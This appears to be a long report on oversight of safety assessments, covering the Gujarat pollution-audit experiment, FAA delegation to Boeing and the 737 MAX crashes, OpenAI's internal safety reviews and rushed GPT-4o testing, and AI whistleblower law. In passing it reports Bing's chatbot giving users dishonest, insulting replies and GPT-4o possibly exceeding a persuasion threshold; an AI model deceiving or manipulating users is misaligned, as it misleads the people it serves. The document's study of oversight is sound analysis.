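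Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest firms. Auditors under the new rules still reported too many particulate readings just below the limit.

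The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures the usual spread between readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules also made the average cut look larger. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the average cut to 0.11 standard deviations, which is still statistically significant.

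Duflo and colleagues tested all four parts as one package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. It does offer some evidence on two of them, accuracy pay and rechecking. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, although the researchers had not assigned that change at random. Auditors working under the old rules also became more accurate after someone had recently rechecked one of their factories. The parts probably depend on one another. A factory can bribe an auditor whom nobody rechecks, and an auditor who needs the factory's business next year still has a reason to be lenient even if someone else sends the payment.

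Two differences may explain why the Gujarat reform worked, while the advisers studied by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman stayed biased even when they could earn money for accuracy. Those advisers still had a client and had already taken the client's side, whereas the Gujarat reform cut the financial tie before the auditor arrived. Many of the Gujarat auditors also seem to have invented readings, which a person can choose to stop doing. Money and rechecks work well against deliberate falsification of something measurable, but there is much less evidence that they correct an honest analyst's biased interpretation.

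### How often random rechecks catch someone

Suppose an independent team rechecks each report with a probability of 20%, and a recheck always exposes an altered report. Someone who alters one report has a 20% chance of being caught. For someone who alters five, the chance of being caught at least once rises to about 67%, because the probability that the team skips all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

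If rechecks expose only half of the altered reports they cover, each altered report's chance of discovery falls from 20% to 10%.

| Altered reports | Chance of being caught if rechecks always expose alterations | Chance if rechecks expose half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 41% |
| 10 | 89% | 65% |
| 20 | 99% | 88% |

Occasional rechecks can deter someone who plans to cheat repeatedly, as long as that person cannot predict which reports the team will pick. They are weak against someone who needs to alter only one important report, because the team would have to recheck 67% of all reports to have a 67% chance of catching that person.

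### What does not carry over to AI

Gujarat had many small factories and, in the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms, but only a few organisations can test the most advanced AI models for serious dangers. A lottery among three evaluators would send each back to the same company repeatedly, so each would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency. Paying evaluators from a central pool could end direct payment by the company, but it would not remove their hope of access to the next model or of a job at the company.

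AI companies also produce few major reports. Gomez and colleagues gave an interval of roughly 110 days between major releases, so five reports would take about a year and a half. By then, rechecks would have a 67% chance of exposing a company that altered all five, but the public might have been using the earlier models for more than a year.

One way around this is to recheck individual tests within each report, as the Gujarat team did with individual readings. If a report contained 50 tests and a company altered five, rechecking ten at random would include at least one altered test about 69% of the time. Rechecking would still not reveal dangers that the company never tested for, or a misleading summary of accurate scores.

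The hardest difference to overcome is that AI safety assessments often have no agreed true value to be checked against. Two engineers who sample the same chimney with the same equipment expect similar readings, but two honest teams testing the same model may get very different scores because scores depend on the testers' effort. A company can keep the exact model, prompts and settings so that a second team can repeat the test, but repeating a weak test only reproduces its reassuring score. Paying evaluators for accuracy could even do harm, because evaluators who earn more for matching a standard recheck have little reason to spend an extra week looking for a danger that the recheck would miss.

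## Boeing employees acting for the regulator, 2005 to 2025

The Gujarat experiment improved audits by taking the choice of auditor away from the factories. In 2005 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs before airlines can fly them, had done roughly the opposite when it let experienced manufacturers choose which of their own employees would do much of the certifying. In 2018 and 2019, two of Boeing's new 737 MAX planes crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. Boeing had made part of the plane's flight-control software much more powerful late in development, and some of the FAA officials who needed to know about the change did not.

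### How the delegation works

The FAA's *Delegated Organizations* explains that American law lets the agency delegate examinations, tests and approvals to qualified private people, which it has done for more than 50 years. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, either manufacturers' employees or independent consultants, each of whom dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) replaced much of that system with one that authorises whole companies. It also made more companies eligible and expanded the kinds of work they could do. A company with enough experience could now appoint the members of its own certification unit with little FAA involvement.

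Boeing called these employees authorised representatives. They checked whether parts of an aircraft met the regulations and approved them on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing paid and supervised them. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing had about 1,500 of them. The FAA office that oversaw the company had about 45 staff, of whom 24 were engineers, or one for every 62 representatives.

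Boeing managers and advisers stood between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions reaching the agency. An international group of regulators later found that this arrangement kept representatives from raising concerns freely. One engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that people under the old one knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. That threat may have been weaker than the engineer remembered, since the House committee describes a case in which the FAA took more than three years to drop an individual engineer whose work it had begun to doubt.

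The FAA had good reasons to delegate. A manufacturer's engineers know a new aircraft better than any visiting inspector, and the FAA could not hire enough specialists to check every part. Regulators in other countries delegate too. The manufacturers' trade association, GAMA (2005), welcomed the rule as a "win-win situation" that would make certification more efficient. The FAA intended to review risky or novel designs itself and delegate routine ones.

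Defenders could also cite the safety record, but it is only weak evidence about the new way of choosing and supervising manufacturers' certification staff. Over the 20 years to 2018, deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation fell by 95%, and from 2010 to 2018 the country's airlines had a single passenger death. Flying was therefore very safe while manufacturers did much of the certifying. But pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control contributed to that record, and many of the aircraft had received their certificates before 2005.

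The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX certification work to Boeing over time. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

### How Boeing described MCAS

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which affected its handling when the nose pointed unusually high. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without a command from the pilots. MCAS took its readings from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the air.

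Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS sound unremarkable. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if that training was needed. In June 2013 Boeing staff recorded their worry that emphasising MCAS as a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system, and an authorised representative agreed.

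Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the team had decided to keep the name MCAS, but according to the record, the team meant to keep it for internal use. The committee accepted that the description used externally was technically accurate, and that Boeing had called MCAS new in some of the material it gave the FAA. The plan softened the information without falsifying it, and the team's reason is recorded with unusual frankness in the minutes.

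In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". The response time assumed in federal guidance is four seconds or less. Boeing noted the slow reaction in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018, but could find no record of sending any of them to the FAA. The same document gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds, so Boeing's engineers had some reason to treat the slow reaction as an exception. Four authorised representatives knew about the test. No rule required them to report it, and the committee found no evidence that they did.

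In December 2015 an authorised representative asked whether one faulty sensor could make MCAS respond wrongly. The same engineer raised a second concern in June 2016, after a test pilot had struggled against repeated activations. Colleagues discussed it and made minor adjustments, but recorded "no real requirement violation" in their notes. Boeing later said its engineers and pilots had expected flight crews to manage the problem with well-understood techniques. The representative had asked the right questions, and colleagues believed the answers they gave. The FAA never heard about the exchange.

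### Who knew about the stronger version

As first designed, MCAS could tilt the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees and worked only at higher speeds. Test pilots then found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. On the morning of 30 March 2016, the programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, and its chief engineer, Michael Teal, approved a version that could tilt the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees and also worked at lower speeds. Teal later told the committee's staff that when he approved MCAS he had not known that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a Boeing pilot had reacted slowly in the simulator. Boeing had given him restricted shares after the aircraft's first flight that January for keeping the programme on schedule.

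At 11:16 that morning Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed an FAA official asking permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual and training material. He wrote that MCAS operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee's staff found no evidence that anyone had told Forkner about it either, and could not establish whether the two events were connected.

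Three FAA offices in the Seattle area had a use for the information.

| FAA office | Its part in the certification | When its staff learned of the stronger MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Certification Office | Flight tests of how the aircraft handled | In 2016, because the change affected tests they took part in |
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Oversight of the work delegated to Boeing | After the first crash |
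| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Training requirements for pilots | After the first crash |

Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA of the change many times and that FAA staff had watched the new version in flight tests. Both statements can be true, since the test staff did know about the change. But Boeing had not updated the certification plans, which would have informed the oversight office, and the test staff did not tell their colleagues. Unlike the 1986 warning at NASA, which was not passed all the way up the hierarchy, this information reached the regulator but not the officials there who were deciding what pilots should learn.

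Meanwhile, the FAA was giving up its own chances to notice problems with MCAS. It had reserved the right to approve two safety analyses that covered the system. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated that analysis's approval to Boeing. The next month it rejected the other because of errors, but at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. It certified the MAX on 8 March 2017.

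The international regulators thought that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a separate technical paper on it. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' other controls. The FAA produced 88 such papers on the MAX, none of them about MCAS. The regulators made this judgement after two crashes, however, and the test staff who knew about the redesign apparently did not see the danger.

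On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard. Boeing's bulletin to airlines on 6 November did not mention MCAS, and neither did the FAA's emergency directive the next day. Boeing named the system in a message to airlines on 10 November. On 10 March 2019 the same sequence brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157. Between the crashes, the FAA drafted a review that found gaps in what Boeing had told it but no "noncompliances". Boeing could therefore meet the requirements while leaving the officials responsible for training with outdated information.

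Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", so the report's harsh language about Boeing's motives deserves some caution. But its account of the failure to share news of the redesign relies largely on documents and agrees with the findings of the international regulators and the Transportation Department's inspector general.

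### The prosecution of Mark Forkner

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. The case focused on what Boeing had told the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, the officials responsible for pilot training. The department agreed to defer prosecution in return for about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. Boeing accepted a statement of facts in which two of its technical pilots had deceived the group. According to the agreement, other Boeing employees had told different FAA officials about the wider use of MCAS, and senior management had not facilitated the misconduct.

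According to prosecutors, Forkner discovered the change on 15 November 2016 while using a simulator. He messaged a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The word "unknowingly" suggests that he did not know about the change when he made his request in March, and so could not have concealed it then. Prosecutors argued that he then kept the discovery from the FAA. According to both prosecutors and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, he asked the agency in January 2017 to delete MCAS from the tables showing pilots how the MAX differed from the earlier 737.

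A grand jury indicted Forkner in October 2021. The judge dismissed two counts before the trial, leaving four counts of wire fraud for allegedly cheating Boeing's airline customers by withholding information that mattered to their purchases. His lawyers replied that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign, and that the messages described a malfunctioning simulator. They called him a scapegoat for the failures of Boeing and the FAA. In March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted him on all four counts after deliberating for less than two hours.

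Boeing admitted that two employees deceived the FAA, and a jury acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. These outcomes do not strictly conflict, because the jury had to decide whether prosecutors had proved a fraud on airlines beyond reasonable doubt. But a company negotiating a settlement benefits from an account that limits the deception to two technical pilots. The House committee's evidence suggests a wider failure, involving managers who approved the redesign, staff who left the plans out of date and FAA employees who did not share what they knew.

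The case against the company lasted much longer. In May 2024 the Justice Department said that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms that December. In May 2025 the department agreed to drop the charge in exchange for $1.1 billion in fines, payments to victims' families and spending on safety and compliance. The judge granted the dismissal in November 2025, despite doubting that it served the public interest. By the end of that year no court had convicted Boeing or any of its employees over the MAX.

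### Pressure on both sides

Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives about pressure in November 2016, when certification of the MAX was at its busiest. Of those who answered, 39% reported "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee got the results from a whistleblower. Its report describes the 39% in one place as having experienced undue pressure and in another as having perceived potential undue pressure, which is a weaker claim. The percentages cover only the representatives who responded, not all 1,500, and frightened employees may have been more or less likely than others to answer. Even so, Boeing had good reason to investigate once it learned that more than a quarter of respondents were afraid to report pressure. Teal and Leverkuhn both knew of the survey and told the committee's staff that they did not see undue pressure as a significant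 problem.

FAA staff expressed similar worries in a survey that ended in February 2020. The agency invited all 7,147 members of its aviation safety organisation, and 1,814 (25%) took part. While 69% felt comfortable reporting safety concerns, 49% believed nobody would address them, and 34% said fear of retribution was one reason colleagues stayed silent. In the certification service, 56% thought outside pressure was interfering with safety decisions.

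Such pressure, or plain deference, can also keep the agency from acting on a warning that does reach it, as the case of an earlier Boeing aircraft, the 787, shows. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that a colleague had proposed enclosing the 787's lithium batteries in a steel container in case they caught fire. FAA managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's certification unit, which judged the container unnecessary. In January 2013, two batteries failed, with fire or smoke. The FAA grounded the aircraft and then required a steel container.

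### The 2020 law

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. Since 2022 the agency has had to approve each new person a company chooses for its certification unit. It must also assign its own advisers to the unit's members, and companies may not stop members from contacting the agency directly. A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer can be fined for harassing or threatening a member to influence a decision, or for giving a member conflicting duties.

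Other parts of the Act deal more directly with what went wrong with MCAS. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command and could cause a disaster if they failed. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the related safety findings.

With MCAS, these duties would probably have helped more than the direct line to the agency. The representative who worried about the sensor and the repeated activations received reassuring answers, and might not have called the FAA even with an advisers' number. A duty to disclose applies whether or not an employee is still worried. The FAA can turn away unqualified people because it approves the appointments, but Boeing still pays those who are accepted, whereas NASA's technical authority had separate funding.

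### Fear of retaliation after the reform

The Act also ordered an expert panel to examine companies with delegated powers. The panel's report to the FAA, published in February 2024, drew on more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews at six company sites. The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff over safety. As Koenig (2024) reported for the Associated Press, employees who checked Boeing's aircraft questioned whether they could raise problems without fear of retaliation. These findings describe what employees believed and do not establish how often Boeing had punished anyone. Fear of retaliation can still stop employees from reporting a problem, whether or not the fear is justified.

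By then Boeing had reorganised the management of its certification unit. According to the panel's summary, reproduced in Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024), the change reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that help decide whom the company furloughs. A ban on threats does little to prevent retaliation through a disappointing pay rise, because a manager can nearly always find another explanation for it. The EPA's inspector general had the same difficulty with the chemical assessors' performance ratings.

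The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone. According to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the agency accepted all of them in September 2024 and said it was tracking the completion of each one.

The basic system remains, and the government's online text of the regulations, eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005), still listed the delegation rules in July 2026. In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years. That September it let the company resume issuing the final safety certificates for some individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. The agency had taken that power away in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787.

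The same month, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The agency said that in one of them, an employee outside the certification unit pressed a member of the unit to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. Congress had outlawed such interference by supervisors about three years earlier.

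## How AI companies' internal safety reporting began, 2022 to 2025

AI companies began reviewing their own models without rules like those for Boeing's certification staff, which set out what the staff had to check and let the FAA take the work back. Each company decided which models needed a review, who would do it and who would hear the result. OpenAI's early arrangements are the best documented, largely because Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Several former leaders gave sworn testimony in the case in 2025 and 2026.

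### A joint board with Microsoft

Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI and built products on its models. In a statement for Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, Microsoft said the two companies had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) in 2021, before any law or outside commitment required one. The companies agreed that models above certain levels of ability needed a review before their first release or use in a product. Staff documented how they had looked for, measured and reduced the risks, and included the results of simulated attacks and, in some cases, outside evaluations. Microsoft then separately reviewed its own products that used the model.

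According to OpenAI (2023), the DSB had to approve either company's decision to deploy such a model, but not the decision to train it. The first such model was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

Two companies checking each other is better than one checking itself, because each can in principle refuse the other's launch. But both stood to earn money from the same models, and in describing the DSB neither company named its members or gave the threshold for a review. A nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI and could dismiss Altman, but in the episodes that later became public, the directors depended on Altman or on chance to learn what the DSB had approved.

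### What Altman said about the joint board

In the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, later learned that the DSB had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives this account in its summary of an extract from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who relied on insiders. Such a misstatement could be a lie, a mistake or confusion about what counted as approval.

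At about the same time, Microsoft was testing a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, with users in India. The test used GPT-4 months before the model's release and without the DSB's approval, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Windows Central. An independent director learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended. Microsoft told The New York Times in June 2024 that its Indian tests had not used OpenAI's models, then acknowledged that some had used an early version of GPT-4 without prior review by the DSB.

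*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI researcher, gave similar testimony at the trial in 2026, though she did not think the model itself had posed a huge risk. The missing review is therefore well established, but it is less clear how much Altman knew about it when he met the directors.

A review might have been useful, because some of the Indian testers were already complaining about the chatbot on a Microsoft forum by late November 2022, according to Futurism, more than two months before Bing's wider launch. After the launch, users received insulting, dishonest and sulky replies. Business Today (2023) reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing, and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. Microsoft could ignore a warning from a partner more easily than a refusal from a board whose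 decisions it had agreed to follow.

The strongest evidence concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, testified in a video deposition played in court on 6 May 2026 that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "No", according to TechYes (2026). She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel.

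Musk's lawyer contended that Altman then released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra, but other reports say that Murati made sure the DSB reviewed it. Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, also testified that Altman had misrepresented the lawyers' view, but according to SarkariForms, she was talking about a launch in India. The Indian test took place about a year before OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, so either McCauley or SarkariForms has probably merged two events.

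Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, included the Turbo episode in a 52-page memo to the independent directors, who later joined him in dismissing Altman on 17 November 2023. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, he said most or all of the memo's screenshots had come from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the DSB had reviewed the model. The memo therefore adds little independent support to Murati's account.

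Sutskever had kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions disappear. He had also sent it as a self-deleting email because he feared leaks. Such messages are designed not to leave the lasting record that an audit trail requires, although a copy of this one survived and became a court exhibit.

Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley all accused Altman under oath of lying to people or misleading them. Altman testified on 12 May 2026 that he disagreed with them, and attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati described her criticism of him as "completely management related", so she was not accusing him of endangering the public. OpenAI's new directors hired a law firm to investigate the dismissal. The firm also found a breakdown in trust, and concluded that nothing Altman had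 done mandated his removal (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, 2024).

Nearly everyone in the dispute had an interest in it. Murati, Sutskever and Musk all run competing AI companies, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats when Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Sutskever also had a reason to protect OpenAI, since he still owned a stake that had risen in value. Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about his 2023 Senate testimony, in which Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI but did not mention an indirect interest through another company.

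There is fairly strong evidence that people at the top of OpenAI received wrong information about safety approvals, but weaker evidence that Altman meant to deceive them. None of these episodes shows that a dangerous model reached the public. The directors could have avoided much of the argument by having the DSB send them its decisions in writing.

OpenAI moved in that direction in December 2023, when it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. A new advisory group would review safety reports and send them to the board as well as executives, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). Executives would still decide on launches, but the board could reverse their decisions. It is unclear when, or whether, the two companies formally ended the DSB. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) was describing its oversight in terms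 of the advisory group and a board committee.

### The rushed testing of GPT-4o

The new framework had its first big test in the spring of 2024, with the model GPT-4o. OpenAI scheduled the launch for 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. One source told Kahn and colleagues that teams had nine days for safety assessments and worked 20 hours a day or more to meet the date. The teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, but this time she said the date could not move.

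A Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal says testers compressed the framework's evaluations for catastrophic risks into one week. The two figures may describe different sets of tests. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper, although many of the dismayed employees had expected the model to pass.

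A member of the testing team replied that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners, acknowledged the stress on staff and promised more time in future.

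The fallback plan is a good answer to the complaint about the party, because it let OpenAI keep the date without committing to the newest version. But the plan still depended on somebody recognising an alarming result, and the team had warned the advisory group that it would have limited time to analyse the scores.

The same source told Kahn and colleagues that OpenAI had not entirely finished or verified the tests by launch day. Later, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed the company's threshold for persuasion, the ability to change what people think or do. OpenAI had rated this risk "medium", and its policy was not to release a model rated "high". The company said that the later tests had a methodological flaw and that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely.

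The explanation about the flaw may be correct, since a badly designed test can overstate a risk as easily as understate it. The argument from safe use is weaker, because a user whom a chatbot has talked into a false belief is unlikely to report a safety incident. NASA's managers had also taken earlier flights as proof that the seals worked.

OpenAI published its *GPT-4o System Card* on 8 August 2024, more than 12 weeks after launching the model. It describes testing by more than 100 outside people, who worked with successive versions of the model from early March to late June. OpenAI had a reason to keep testing past May, because the card focuses on speech and the company had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. But people who used the text version before the card came out did not have its account of the model's tests and risks.

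In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had days to do work on later models that had taken months with GPT-4. OpenAI answered that automation had made its testing more efficient. The same month, the company dropped persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and said it would address it through other policies. A dispute about persuasion, like the one over GPT-4o, would therefore no longer determine whether the framework allowed a launch.

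### The chief executive on the safety committee

Two weeks after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI's directors formed a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board on the risks of powerful AI. They announced it together with the news that OpenAI was training its next major model, according to Nover's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*. Altman was one of four directors on the committee, which also included the company's chief scientist and its heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment and security.

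As a member of the committee, Altman would help advise the board on whether to overrule his own decisions. He would also hear what his critics told the committee, so a researcher who thought a launch was premature would have to say so in front of the head of their company, who wanted the launch. Any chief executive in that seat would have had the same conflict of interest. The heads of the safety teams had a milder conflict, because they were judging work they had supervised.

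Executives know more about a model than part-time directors do, so a committee has reason to have them brief it, but they can leave before it decides. American law already kept managers off the audit committees of listed companies because of a similar conflict of interest.

Such a committee had to judge disputes like the one over OpenAI's next model, o1. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman wanted to release o1 almost as soon as the company had trained it, largely to impress investors in a funding round. Many of the teams under Murati thought it was not ready, but Altman overruled them. Staff were still refining the model's behaviour after its release on 12 September 2024, although they would normally have finished that work beforehand.

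OpenAI responded with a statement from two committee members, the computer scientist Zico Kolter and former National Security Agency director Paul Nakasone, who said the release had "demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations". The anonymous complaints were partly about o1's inconsistent performance, which is more a commercial problem than a safety one, so they do not show that the committee misjudged the risks.

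On 16 September OpenAI announced that Altman had left the committee, leaving only directors from outside the company's management. Kolter became its chair, and it gained the power to delay a launch. Altman's departure ended the most obvious conflict of interest, but the committee still relied on the company's managers to brief it, much as the directors of 2022 had relied on Altman. One member, Adam D'Angelo, also ran Quora, whose chatbot service gives its customers access to OpenAI's models.

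When OpenAI reorganised its business as a for-profit corporation in October 2025, agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California kept the committee under the nonprofit. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but attends the corporation's board meetings only as an observer. Altman, though, was still chief executive of both organisations in May 2026. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman that month whether he could fire himself, he replied that he had "no present intent of doing so."

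### What researchers could publish

A company can bar its researchers from publishing a finding even after it has passed every internal review. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement terms. According to *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he estimated in August that the company had lost nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches human abilities. He also said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what researchers could publish about AGI's risks. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

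Miles Brundage, who led the team advising OpenAI on whether it was ready for more powerful AI, made a milder complaint when he resigned in October 2024. He wrote that it is reasonable for a company to have some limits on publishing, and that he had helped write OpenAI's rules, but the limits had become too much for him. OpenAI said it supported his decision to continue his policy research outside the industry. It disbanded his team, and the economists who had recently belonged to it moved under the company's new chief economist. Brundage later led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*.

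In December 2025 Wired reported that at least two OpenAI economists had left in recent months, and that the company had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. One of them, Tom Cunningham, had written in a parting message to colleagues that the team faced a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. He went to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

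After he left, Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that the company should not avoid hard subjects but, because it was putting AI into the world, should also build solutions to the problems it studied. A spokesperson said the team's work was rigorous and had expanded since the company hired its chief economist. Kwon's argument is reasonable as company policy, but it gives managers a reason to hold back a finding about job losses until they have something encouraging to publish with it. Wired's sources described a reluctance to publish, which is harder to prove than the deletion of a paragraph.

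In September 2025, two current and two former employees of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave Congress documents about the company's research on children who use its virtual-reality products. They alleged that Meta had tightened its rules for studying sensitive subjects about six weeks after another employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research in 2021. Under the new rules, they said, researchers could involve lawyers from the start, which might let the company keep their findings confidential as legal advice. Researchers could also write more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal".

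One of the former employees, Jason Sattizahn, said a manager had ordered him to delete a recording of a teenager saying that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Meta replied that privacy law required it to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. It also said the employees had combined a few examples into a false narrative, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since the start of 2022.

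The privacy rule is real and could justify deleting the recording, but it would not justify leaving the danger out of a report that identified nobody. Readers cannot tell from the number of approved studies what lawyers removed from them.

In a separate case over harm to teenagers, a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled in October 2025 that Meta could not keep some of its lawyers' advice to researchers confidential. The advice was about removing or limiting findings, and the judge thought it was meant to reduce the company's legal liability. Meta said these were routine conversations between lawyers and clients and that nobody had deleted any research findings.

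## Disclosure rules and protection for AI staff who report, 2024 to 2026

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and the terms also forbade them to mention that the promise existed. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused, said that his equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. A departing researcher who had watched a manager soften a finding might have had to accept a similar loss to remain free to talk about it.

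OpenAI released former employees from these terms after the news site Vox exposed them. Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's equity and that he had not known about the clauses allowing it to. Vox then published company documents that contained such clauses and his signature. Fortune (2025) reported a court declaration by Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, who said that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor. Altman may also have signed the documents without reading every clause. But the threat of losing equity could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out.

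### The right to warn

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprints in full. They argued that AI companies knew far more about the risks of their models than anyone else and had little obligation to share what they knew. Whistleblower laws were a poor fit because they mostly protect people who report illegal activity, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

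The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. It also asked them to support open criticism as long as trade secrets are protected, and not to punish staff who go public with confidential information after other channels have failed. The last request was the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed.

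Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for calling the company reckless but offering few details. The criticism is fair, although people still bound by confidentiality agreements could not easily have given them. OpenAI pointed to its anonymous hotline and its new safety committee, which then included Altman.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, turned part of the letter into law and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and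 the results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. They can do this in a system card.

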